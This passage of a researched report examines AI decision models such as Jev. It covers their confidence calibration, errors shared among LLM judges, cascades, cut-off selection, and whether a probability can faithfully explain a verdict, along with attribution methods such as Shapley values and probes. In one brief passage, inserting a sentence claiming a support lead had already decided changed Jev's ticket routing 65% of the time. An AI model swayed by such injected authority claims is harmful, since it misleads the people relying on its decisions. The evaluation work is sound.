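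Jev's confidence had an AUROC below 0.45 on five criteria across the panels, and its levels on all five were too low on average. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that confidence is a poor guide to errors where a model errs mostly in one direction. This makes sense, because a judge that applies a stricter standard than the raters will be wrong about clear cases as well as doubtful ones. One exception is vocabulary in the essays, where Jev's levels were also far too low but its confidence still had an AUROC of 0.62. The researchers picked out these criteria after seeing the results, so the explanation needs a new test.

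Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be right and the raters wrong. One of the five criteria, the factual accuracy of the LFQA answers, has an AUROC of 0.41. One of these answers claims that LED televisions create their images with light-emitting diodes, but most such televisions are LCD screens with LED lighting behind them. Two of three raters called the answer entirely accurate. Jev and the three LLM judges chose "partially accurate", and the LLM judges named the false claim in their explanations. The test counts Jev's verdict as an error.

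### The same wrong answers from other judges

A manager who doubts a confident verdict might ask a second model. To test how much this would help, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels, 84 in all, and looked up the LLM judges' verdicts on the same questions. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Some repetition would occur by chance, since a scale with three levels has only two wrong answers. To estimate how much, the researchers counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer as Jev to other items with the same criterion and label. Suppose the raters put a reply at level 2 and Jev puts it at level 1. If an LLM judge puts half of all other level-2 replies at level 1, it has a 50% chance of repeating the error even if nothing about this reply misled both models. Over all 252 verdicts, the repetition rate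 expected by chance is 50.3%.

Many of the errors could be matters of opinion, since the raters had disagreed among themselves on most of these items. The errors on the health replies can't be explained that way, because the physicians who supplied the labels had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 replies. The LLM judges repeated Jev's confident errors on these replies in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if the judges erred independently of Jev.

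The Decider's share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. The essays were the exception, with 16 repeats out of 36, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The LLM judges were also wrong about all 12 of those essays, often by more than the Decider.

The LLM judges were also more likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was more confident. On LFQA, they repeated 52.1% of the errors it made with confidence between 0.25 and 0.5, and 92.8% of those it made with confidence of 0.75 or above. A second opinion from an LLM is therefore least likely to catch errors in Jev's most confident verdicts, which a manager would be most inclined to accept without checking.

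When judges tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose two judges each answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68 questions and be right on 64 of those, or 94%. If the second judge repeats 15 of the first one's 20 errors, they agree on 90 questions and are right on 75 of those, or 83%, only slightly better than the 80% for one judge alone.

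Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. The middle verdict of Rao and Callison-Burch's three LLM judges was never more accurate than the best single judge, and adding Jev as a fourth vote made no significant difference. On six of the seven panels, all four judges were wrong on the same questions about 17% to 32% of the time, and on the essays about 64% of the time. In those cases, a combined verdict could have been right only if it was a level that none of the judges had picked.

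The researchers can't tell why the errors coincide. The models may have been trained on similar data, or they may all tend to avoid the top levels, which could also explain the negative offsets. They may also apply criteria more literally than people do. On Topical-Chat, for example, raters judged whether a reply makes good use of a given fact. In three of the conversations, the data contained only a placeholder indicating that there was no fact. The raters still answered yes for almost all the replies, while Jev and the LLM judges mostly answered no. The Decider agreed with the raters on 16 of the 18 replies.

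Shared errors also weaken TypeSafe's launch results, which used GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 as reference models. Neither was among the judges in this study, but costlier models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. If the two reference models also share these errors, the launch tests counted many of them as successes.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a costlier model

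A cascade accepts a cheap model's verdict when the model is confident and otherwise sends the case to a more expensive model, the fallback. Jev seems well suited to the first stage because it judged all nine panels in 29 seconds for 6.3 cents. Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times, and they took 30 to 220 times as long.

The cost ratios depend on how the LLM judges work. When they read a whole rubric at once, as Jev does, the ratios fell to 16, 54 and 182. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more expensive model, the ratio rose to 984. TypeSafe's own claim, reported by @IT as up to 444.6 times cheaper and 193.6 times faster than the models in its tests, is therefore within the range that independent researchers have measured. The LLM judges also reasoned before they answered. Turning this off would narrow the cost gap, but the effect on accuracy is unknown.

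One might expect a cascade to be more accurate than either of its models, because each would handle the cases it is better at. The two agree by design on every case that Jev passes on, however, so only the cases that Jev keeps can make the cascade better than the fallback alone:

cascade's accuracy − fallback's accuracy = share kept × (Jev's accuracy on kept cases − fallback's accuracy on kept cases)

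One of the cascades that Rao and Callison-Burch replayed shows how this works. On HelpSteer2, Jev kept its 301 verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.30 and passed 51 to Gemini:

| | Right on the 301 kept | Right on the 51 passed on | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 164 | 7 | 48.6% |
| Gemini alone | 169 | 22 | 54.3% |
| Cascade | 164 | 22 | 52.8% |

Only 7 of Jev's 51 low-confidence verdicts were right, so its low confidence was a good sign of error. The cascade, which passed these cases to Gemini, was more accurate than Jev alone but did not beat Gemini alone, because Gemini was also slightly better on the cases Jev kept. To beat Gemini, the cascade would need Jev to be right on kept cases that Gemini gets wrong, and these are rare because the two models tend to make the same errors.

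With the cheaper LLM judges as fallbacks, cascades that started with Jev gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge in any panel or setting. Even this figure overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same items on which they measured it. With costlier fallbacks, the gain over the best single judge of either tier was at most 1.7 points. Cascades that started with the Decider also gained at most 1.7 points with the cheaper fallbacks, largely because the Decider was already the best judge on most panels.

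For each panel, the researchers used half of the items to choose a confidence cut-off at which the cascade matched the accuracy of the best LLM judge, then tested it on the other half. On seven of the nine panels, the cascade cost less than half as much as that judge, and its accuracy on the new items ranged from 1.8 points below the judge's to 1.2 points above. It saved almost nothing on the essays, where confidence didn't indicate which verdicts to keep.

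On FED-Turn, Jev's Score questions, already more accurate than its Choice questions, also beat every cascade, at about a 650th of Gemini's cost.

### Choosing a cut-off on labelled cases

A manager who wants to accept confident verdicts without checking them needs a confidence cut-off. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?*, a software vendor's guide, reports that TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5. These can only be starting points, because the error rate at high confidence varied so much between panels and even between criteria.

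Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* describes how to choose a confidence cut-off from data. The company tested its decision model, Snowflake Decision, by having it sort complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau into seven categories, such as mortgages and debt collection. After a first look at 300 complaints, the company's tester used another 300 to choose the cut-off. The tester tried every confidence value the model gave for these and kept the one with the most answers at or above it, provided that there were at least 100 such answers and at most 5% of them were wrong. The resulting cut-off was about 0.906, with 131 answers accepted, six of them wrong.

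An error rate of 6 in 131, or 4.6%, is not yet a safe estimate. In so small a sample, the true rate could easily be as high as 9%. The choice itself also favours a cut-off that got lucky on these particular complaints. The tester therefore applied the same cut-off to 3,000 later complaints that had played no part in choosing it:

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
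|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, picked arbitrarily | 2,340 | 158 | 6.75% | 7.67% |
| 0.906, chosen on 300 complaints | 1,524 | 55 | 3.61% | 4.50% |

The chosen cut-off kept the error rate below 5% even at the upper limit, while a round cut-off of 0.8 did not. With the chosen cut-off, people would have to review 1,476 complaints instead of 660. Of those 1,476 answers, 307 were wrong, or about one in five.

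Credit reporting's share of the complaints rose from 32.7% in the first 300 to 60.7% in the final 3,000. The model was also more accurate on the final set (87.9%) than on the complaints used to choose the cut-off (82.7%), so easier cases may explain part of the good result. Snowflake used the Bureau's recorded categories as labels without checking them. Because the company was testing its own product, the procedure is more useful to other developers than the reported result.

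Abnormal similarly checked the model it had trained. It chose a cut-off to give 99% precision on a separate fifth of the emails, and that cut-off gave 98.6% on the rest. The small drop is reassuring, but both parts came from the same set of synthetic emails, so the check doesn't show how well the cut-off would work on other kinds of mail.

A single cut-off for the whole desk could still hide a question on which confidence doesn't track errors, as happened for engaging replies on PersonaChat. The manager needs enough labels to calculate the error rate for each question. After launch, a review queue of only doubtful verdicts would miss confident errors, so PromptQL advises sampling confident answers too. A person should check that sample, since an LLM judge would probably repeat most of the errors in it.

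## Whether a probability can be a faithful explanation

An employee learns that the support desk's software has held back the reply about the double charge and asks why. The manager can answer that P(yes) was 0.69 and that only replies above 0.8 go out unchecked. Both numbers may be sound if the manager has tested the model and chosen the cut-off on labelled replies. But the employee still doesn't know whether anything is wrong with the reply or, if so, what it is.

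### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to distinguish the two, because an explanation can have either quality without the other. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could make sense of it. If researchers instead asked readers which words they would have relied on and presented the answers as the model's reasons, readers would find the explanation entirely convincing, although it would have nothing to do with the model.

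Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A bare probability is less dangerous in this respect because it includes no reasoning for the judge to believe.

Their guidelines for testing faithfulness also show why calibration is a separate property. They argue that such a test shouldn't use labels, because a faithful method has to explain wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Calibration error and AUROC depend on labels. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that scientists use. Reliability means that the model's predictions match the world, and faithfulness means that the explanation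 matches the model. Temperature scaling, for instance, can bring the probabilities closer to the labels without changing how the network processes the reply.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights don't reflect how the model decides. Similarly, Jev's confidence can help a manager choose which verdicts to check without explaining any of them.

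### One probability from different processes

The case against the number as an explanation rests on three premises:

1. A faithful explanation represents the process that produced the verdict.
2. When two processes differ in ways that matter, faithful explanations of them differ too.
3. The same probability can come from processes that differ in ways that matter.

If all three are true, the probability alone is not a faithful explanation, because it can stay the same when a faithful explanation would have to change.

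A classifier small enough to write down shows how this happens. It checks whether a reply gives a date for the refund (a is 1 if so and 0 if not) and whether the reply is polite (b is 1 if so and 0 if not). Then it computes

logit = −1 + 2a + 2b

Here "logit" means the yes logit minus the no logit. P(yes) is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), which is the softmax for two answers.

| Reply | a | b | Logit | P(yes) |
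|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date, not polite | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Date only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Polite only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Date and polite | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The classifier returns yes with a probability of 0.73 for both a curt reply that gives a date and a polite one that leaves the customer unsure, even though the manager would gladly send the first and would not send the second.

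With this classifier, the manager could clear up the doubt by looking at the reply, because the formula is known. With a real decision model, the manager can read the reply but not the formula. Two other classifiers would both return 0.73 for a polite reply that gives a date. The first computes −1 + 2a and ignores the tone, while the second computes −1 + 2b and ignores the date. If the employee makes the reply curt but keeps the date, the first still returns 0.73, but the second drops to 0.27.

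Large models have the same problem. Jev returns probabilities to two decimal places, so a yes/no question has only 101 possible results. The number of possible replies is practically unlimited, so some replies with very different merits must receive the same probability.

### A baseline that never reads the answer

Good test results may not show that a model is responding to the right things, as the LFQA panel in the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch illustrates. Some of the panel's long answers come from ChatGPT and others from Reddit users. The researchers calculated how often one could match the raters' labels knowing only which of the two had written each answer. This baseline was right on 68.1% of the questions, compared with 61.1% for always picking the most common level for each criterion regardless of the writer. Jev, with Choice questions, was right on 68.7%, and neither Jev nor any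 of the three LLM judges differed significantly from the 68.1% baseline.

These figures don't show that Jev used the writer's identity. Jev was not told who wrote an answer, though the style could give it away. They show only that accuracy on this panel can't rule out such a shortcut, because a process that ignores the content does about as well. (The baseline has a small advantage, since the researchers fitted it to the same answers on which they scored it.)

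Jev and the baseline reached their near-equal totals in quite different ways. On the factual accuracy of the answers, Jev matched about 41% of the labels and the baseline 57%. On formality and the amount of information, Jev matched 82% to 83% and the baseline 73% to 74%. Jev and the LLM judges also scored higher than the baseline on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more (0.43 to 0.51, compared with 0.28), although the researchers didn't test this difference for significance. Jev did more than reproduce the baseline's verdicts, but style may still have been one of several cues.

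Oh and Jin argue that a model can predict every outcome correctly without working the same way as the thing it predicts. A judge that always matched the raters could likewise reach its verdicts by a process that no rater uses.

### Whether the number is faithful to something

The number does accurately measure how strongly the model's output favours yes over no. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and it has explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms. A 0.69 matches the output for one reply because it is that output, but it has no steps and produces no output for any other reply. It is therefore at best a single data point about the model's behaviour.

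With a cut-off of 0.5, "yes, because 0.69 is more than 0.5" accurately describes the last step in reaching the verdict. But the same sentence, with a different number, is true of every yes the model returns, whether the reply is polite and has no date or is curt and has one.

An accurate account of a real step can be useless even when it mentions specific words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine systems in which one part highlights some words of a text and another decides from those words alone. The highlights are faithful because the second part receives nothing else. But the first part could choose the verdict itself and encode it in the highlights, for example by highlighting words near the start for yes and near the end for no. To test whether such codes were possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier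 to predict a system's verdict from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system that sorted news articles into four topics, the predictions were correct 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the system used a code, but nothing in its design prevented one.

P(yes) would generally pass a common test of explanations, which replaces the model's weights with random numbers and checks whether the method's output changes. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), earlier research showed that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same. Lyu and colleagues caution that passing such a test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because these tests can only expose unfaithful ones.

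A more revealing test is whether the explanation could turn out to be wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that one can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim about the model. "The model relied on the refund date" can be made into such a claim, for example that P(yes) will fall if the employee removes the date. If it doesn't fall, that counts against the explanation. No such experiment could count against 0.69, because the number implies nothing about any other version of the reply.

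### Explanations that help with prediction

Not everyone agrees that a faithful explanation has to represent the process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that can disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses one such test to define a faithful explanation as one that makes it easier to predict the model's answers to similar inputs. An observer sees the model's answer, once with the explanation and once without it, and each time predicts the answer to a slightly altered question. Showing the answer both times is sensible because, as Lyu and colleagues warn, an explanation can otherwise score well just by giving away the label.

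By this standard, the probability has some value. In the small classifier, a reply scored 0.95 is still a yes if it loses either the date or the politeness, but a reply scored 0.73 becomes a no if it loses the one feature it has. Someone who knew only that both verdicts were yes would miss this difference. A real model's verdict at 0.51 is also more likely to flip after a small edit than one at 0.99.

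The number doesn't help predict which edit will flip the verdict. The manager who sees 0.73 beside a polite reply with a date can't tell whether a curt version would pass, because that depends on which of the two classifiers produced the number. If the explanation were "Yes, because the reply gives a date", and it was true, the manager could predict that a curt version would pass and that a version without the date would not. So even if a faithful explanation only has to help with prediction, the number is still a poor one, though it has some value.

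### Which differences matter

The same model may add up numbers in a different order on different computers, and no reader needs an explanation to report this. The argument against treating a probability as a faithful explanation therefore depends on which differences in computation matter, and that depends on what the reader wants to do.

In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for highlighted words. A person affected by a decision may want to dispute it, for example by pointing out that the model ignored something. A developer may want to know whether the model used the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. And someone who doesn't know the right answer may want advice on how far to trust the model. A tested confidence number can help with advice. But the employee with the held reply and a developer looking for a fault need to know whether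 the problem was a missing date or a curt tone, which the number doesn't show.

Some researchers would object that two models with the same behaviour don't differ in any way that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg found in 2020 that much work on faithfulness rests on what they call the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption. They point out that sorting algorithms all turn a list into the same sorted list but use different steps.

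The argument against the probability as a faithful explanation holds whichever side of this dispute is right. The classifier that checks for a date and the one that checks for politeness both return 0.73 for a polite reply with a date, but they give different results for other replies, so even under the Model Assumption they use different reasoning. Under that assumption, an explanation that covered a model's behaviour on every possible reply would escape this objection, but a single probability covers only one reply.

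### Whether any explanation could pass

If a faithful explanation had to represent the whole process, only something like the full copy of the weights would qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation is by definition an approximation that loses information, so it will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and complain that researchers keep refuting one method after another with a counter-example. The argument against the number also relies on a counter-example, a pair of replies that share a 0.73. It would be unfair to reject the number for a failing that every explanation has.

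Their solution is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method may be faithful enough for some models, tasks or inputs but not for others. "Because the reply gives a date" is an incomplete account of the small classifier because it omits the starting value of −1, the weight of 2 and any mention of politeness. But it correctly identifies what raised the score of the curt reply with a date, and it would be false of the polite reply without one.

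On a graded scale, the number could also count as partly faithful. Someone who knows the formula can infer from 0.27 that the reply has neither feature and from 0.95 that it has both. Only 0.73 is ambiguous. But most of this explanation comes from the formula, and the number only identifies a row in the table. Without the formula, none of the three values identifies a feature of the reply, so the number alone doesn't explain any verdict, while a rough reason is wrong or misleading about only some of them.

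The argument still holds if "represents the process" means only representing the differences that matter for a given use, well enough for that use. Requiring every detail would be too strong, and the probability doesn't meet even the weaker requirement.

### Explaining an action and explaining a verdict

An email program flags messages as phishing when a decision model's probability exceeds 0.90. Its log for one message reads "Flagged because 0.93 exceeds 0.90". This fully explains what the program did, because the program used only the model's probability and the cut-off. It would have flagged any message with a probability of 0.93 and let through any with 0.89. If the program had instead used a list of blocked senders, the log entry would have been false.

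None of this explains why the model's output was 0.93. The model may have responded to a suspicious link or to an unusual greeting, and the program would have blocked the message in either case. The sender can learn from the log that the cut-off was 0.90 and complain that it is too low. But to dispute the verdict that the message is phishing, the sender needs to know what the model responded to.

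US credit law distinguishes explaining a denial from explaining the score behind it. Under Regulation B, a lender that denies an application must state the principal reasons, and failure to reach the qualifying score doesn't count as one. In a sample notice from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the lender first explains the denial by telling the applicant that the application did not score enough points. The lender then explains the low score by listing reasons such as insufficient bank references or the number of recent credit inquiries.

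The law also shows that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the regulation, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant who learns that too many credit inquiries lowered their score can check whether the count is right without knowing how many points each inquiry deducted.

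A lender can read off such reasons if it uses logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The small classifier for support replies is an example. It computes −1 + 2 + 0 for a curt reply with a date and −1 + 0 + 2 for a polite reply without one. The separate terms show what raised each score, but both totals are 1, so the explanation is lost before the model converts the total into a probability.

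The terms explain the verdict only if the features measure what their names suggest. If the classifier sets b to 1 whenever a reply contains the word "please", then "politeness added 2" describes the arithmetic correctly but will mislead anyone who thinks politeness means more than using that word. A large neural network has no such list of terms, because its logits come from many layers of calculation in which the effect of one word can depend on all the others.

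### What an explanation has to account for

For the email program, a number and a cut-off are enough. The number measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and a tested cut-off turns this into a rule for when to act. The number is also what an explanation of the verdict has to explain. The faithfulness tests that Shanklin and colleagues compare all change the input and check whether a score, such as the probability or logit of the model's answer, moves as the explanation implies.

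A verdict alone is often too coarse for this. If the employee removes the polite phrases from a reply that also gives a date, the small classifier's P(yes) falls from 0.95 to 0.73. The verdict is yes both times, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would wrongly conclude that politeness made no difference.

The probability also determines which answers the explanation has to compare. In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg cite social science research which found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. With P(yes), the alternative is no. If the developer adds "cannot assess" to the permitted answers, the explanation also has to cover why the model answered yes rather than "cannot assess".

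One must also choose whether to explain the probability or the logit. In the small classifier, a date always adds 2 to the logit. It adds 46 percentage points to P(yes) if the reply is curt, but only 22 if it is polite, because the probability is already high. "The date added 46 points" is therefore true only of the curt reply, although the date has the same weight in the formula for both. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo use the logit in their method for finding the reasons for a credit denial, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse. The method divides the difference between the rejected applicant's logit and that of an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history.

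For the reply about the double charge, the logit is 0.8, the gap that produced the 0.69. One explanation might assign +1.5 to the promise of a refund within ten days, −0.4 to the brevity of the reply and −0.3 to the model's starting point. Another might assign the entire 0.8 to the polite tone. Both add up to 0.8, so we can't tell from the total which is closer to the truth. To find out, we have to change the reply and measure how P(yes) changes.

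## Finding what a classifier relied on when it writes no text

The two candidate explanations of the 0.69 lead to different predictions. If the promise of a refund within ten days added 1.5 to the logit and the polite tone added nothing, removing the promise should lower P(yes) to 0.33, and removing the polite phrases should leave it at 0.69. If the tone accounts for the whole logit of 0.8, P(yes) should stay at 0.69 without the promise and fall to 0.50 without the polite phrases. The manager can make each edit separately, ask the same question again and see which prediction holds.

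### Deleting, replacing and adding words

The test needs only the returned probability, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. The manager records P(yes) for the original reply and divides the reply into units, such as words or sentences. The manager then removes one unit, sends the rest with the same question and options, and subtracts the new P(yes) from the original one. Repeating this for every unit gives an attribution, a set of numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

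Because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and its answers vary slightly between identical requests, a fall from 0.69 to 0.68 means little. The manager should first send the unedited reply several times, then ignore any change that stays within the range of those results.

Rounding matters most near 0 and 1, where a large change in the logit barely changes the probability. A returned 0.99 could come from any logit between about 4.2 and 5.3.

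Deleting "within ten days" tests whether the phrase affects P(yes), but not why. To test whether the length of the deadline matters, the manager can change the phrase to "within ten weeks". If P(yes) stays at 0.69, the model probably responded to the presence of a deadline and not to its length. Researchers call such edits counterfactual tests.

Adding text to the input can also help show what a classifier relied on. Tech Trenches cites an evaluation in which adding a sentence claiming that a support lead had already decided changed Jev's routing of tickets 65% of the time. Jev's confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.62. The test revealed an influence that few managers would accept as a reason, but it doesn't explain how Jev routes tickets without such a sentence.

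Decision models make these tests fast and inexpensive. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran up to 512 edited versions of each text through five open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The faster models took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per text, while an LLM that wrote out its answers took 4 to 41 minutes. At Jev's price, 512 requests of 150 tokens each would cost about a third of a cent.

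### When either of two sentences is enough

Suppose another reply contains the sentences "We have refunded the second charge" (A) and "The money will be back on your card by Friday" (B). P(yes) is 0.95 if the reply contains at least one of them and 0.05 if it contains neither. Deleting only one of them, whether A or B, leaves P(yes) at 0.95. A manager who looked only at these two results might conclude that neither sentence matters, although deleting both lowers P(yes) by 0.90.

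Shapley values avoid this mistake. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine starting with neither sentence and adding them one at a time. Each sentence gets credit for the rise in P(yes) when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With v as the P(yes) for a given set of sentences, the value for A is

½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½ (0.95 − 0.05) + ½ (0.95 − 0.95) = 0.45

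B also gets 0.45. The two values add up to 0.90, the full difference between a reply with both sentences and one with neither.

Both results are correct. The deletion result says that the model doesn't need A as long as B is there, which helps an employee who wants to shorten the reply. It omits that A would have been enough by itself. The Shapley values say that the sentences contributed equally and together account for the 0.90, but they omit how the sentences work together. Three quite different patterns give the same 0.45:

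| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Drop when A is deleted | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Both are needed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Each adds half | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A reader who sees "0.45 each" may expect P(yes) to fall to 0.50 without A. That happens only in the last pattern.

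With two sentences, the manager can report all four probabilities, which contain everything in the other columns. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, uses a rule that needs only the model's answers to the text alone, the image alone, and both together. If each input alone produces the same answer as both together, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both.

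Longer texts have too many combinations of sentences to try them all. Twenty sentences have more than a million, so programs try a sample. KernelSHAP, one of the methods Delaunay tested, estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum to the sampled results.

A separate number, the interaction, can supply the missing information about how two sentences combine. In the simplest case it is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is −0.90 if either sentence is enough, 0.90 if both are needed and 0 if each adds half. To test whether interactions can be recovered from samples, Delaunay planted rules in the question. For example, the model had to treat a routine patient note as an emergency if the note contained "velvet" or "cobalt". For such either-or rules, the estimated interactions recovered the pattern in 89.3% to 100% of cases when he used logits and in 57.1% to 82.1% when he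 used probabilities. The test depends on the model obeying the planted rule, which the smallest model did only 33.7% of the time.

### Gradients and probes

A developer who has a model's weights can also compute a gradient. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which P(yes) would change if those numbers changed slightly. A single calculation covers every word in the text.

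Gradients can miss the same thing as single deletions. Let a and b run from 0 to 1 and measure how far each of the two sentences is present, and suppose the model computes

P(yes) = 0.05 + 0.9(a + b − ab)

This gives 0.95 with one or both sentences and 0.05 with neither. The gradient for a is 0.9(1 − b), which is zero when B is fully present. Integrated gradients, a refinement of the method, average the gradient on the way from an empty input to the full one. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the average of 0.9(1 − b) is 0.45, the same as the Shapley value. (The two methods don't always agree.)

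Customers can't compute gradients for Jev because its weights are not public (*What Can't Jev Decide?*, 2026). The study also tested 23 open configurations with the same interface, but gradients from an open model explain only that model. An open model might return the same verdicts as Jev while relying on different words.

Engineers can use probes to look for the reasons behind a verdict, as well as to estimate a judge's confidence. An engineer could train a probe to predict from the network's internal values whether a reply names a date. If the probe succeeds, those values contain that information, but the network may not use it for its verdict. To find out, the engineer has to alter the values the probe reads and check whether P(yes) changes.

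It can also be unclear what a probe has learned to detect. A probe that an engineer names "date detector" may respond to digits. Gulati and Wunder trained probes on the internal values of three open models that judged answers to maths problems. The probes helped find wrong answers, but the models were usually right about which answers were correct, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the probes detected correctness or the model's belief that an answer was correct. For every model, probes also became less accurate when moved from one set of maths problems to another.

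### A part of the input that gives the same score

A researcher can also search for a small part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the verdict. That part can make the classifier more certain than the full input does. When Delaunay kept only the highest-ranked words of emergency-room notes, his smallest model often became more certain, because the other sentences had diluted the evidence. An explanation made up of only those words would omit whatever had lowered the score.

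*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, a paper from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, presents a method for finding what an image classifier relied on. The method searches many regions of an image for those that get about the same confidence as the whole image, and prefers smaller regions among equally good ones. It needs only the classifier's output, and the regions can include parts that count against the answer. The paper reports stable results on four networks.

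To apply the same idea to the reply about the double charge, we would look for a few phrases that together get 0.69 without the rest of the reply. They might include the promise of a refund and a vague remark that kept the probability from reaching 0.95. These phrases would be more informative than the promise alone, but they wouldn't prove that the model processed the full reply in the same way, since very different texts can get 0.69.

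### Unfamiliar inputs and conflicting methods

Edited texts may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If deleting words leaves "We will refund the second to your within ten", the broken grammar may itself cause a fall in P(yes). Delaunay's results suggest that this effect can be large. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deleting random words lowered the probability of the smallest model's answer by 0.195 on average, while replacing them with a placeholder lowered it by 0.297. Both edits removed random words, so much of the additional fall probably came from the odd placeholder.

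The manager can reduce the problem by removing whole sentences or rewriting them fluently, and by trusting an effect only if several kinds of edit produce it. Researchers with access to the weights sometimes retrain the model on texts with words missing, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. But they are then testing a different model from the one the manager wanted to know about.

Critics also object that different methods produce different explanations for the same verdict. Some of these conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things. For example, single deletion scores A at 0 and the Shapley method scores it at 0.45. A manager can choose between them by first deciding what to measure.

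Other conflicts are harder to settle. Delaunay generated a set of emergency-room notes himself, so he knew which sentences should decide how urgent each case was. About 55% of the words that single deletion ranked highest were in those sentences, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and about 33% for a random ranking. But when he removed each method's top words, removing KernelSHAP's lowered the probability slightly more, by an average of 0.453 compared with 0.433 for single deletion. The first test measures whether a method finds the words that ought to matter, but the model may have relied on others. The second measures what affects the model, so it is the better guide to faithfulness, though the difference is small and comes from one small model.

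### Extracted passages that a legal expert rejected

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked whether passages extracted to explain a classifier's predictions would persuade a lawyer. They trained a classifier to predict from court documents whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Its F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 0.77. They used two methods to extract passages meant to explain its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that yields the same prediction on its own and whose removal changes the prediction. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

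A legal expert read the extracts from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. Without seeing the rest of the document, the expert judged whether the extracts supported that outcome and whether they were sufficient to reach it. ISR's extracts failed on both counts in nine cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second lawyer had selected passages from the same documents by hand, mostly whole paragraphs. The expert found these far more sufficient, although they were shorter in total than MaRC's extracts.

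The expert judged the extracts' plausibility, which doesn't settle whether they were faithful. The classifier may have relied on scraps of text that no lawyer would cite, in which case the extracts were faithful and exposed a bad classifier. Or it may have relied on whole sentences, of which the methods extracted only fragments.

In an automatic test where 1 means that the extracts alone fully preserve the classifier's confidence, MaRC scored 0.61, ISR 0.28 and randomly chosen passages 0.25. MaRC's extracts therefore probably contain much of what the classifier used, while the evidence that ISR's do is weak. But ISR did better than MaRC when Namazov and colleagues retrained the classifier on texts with the important words removed. The failure rates are rough because they come from ten cases and one expert, but fragments like these would be useless to an applicant who wanted to dispute a prediction.

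### From words to a rule

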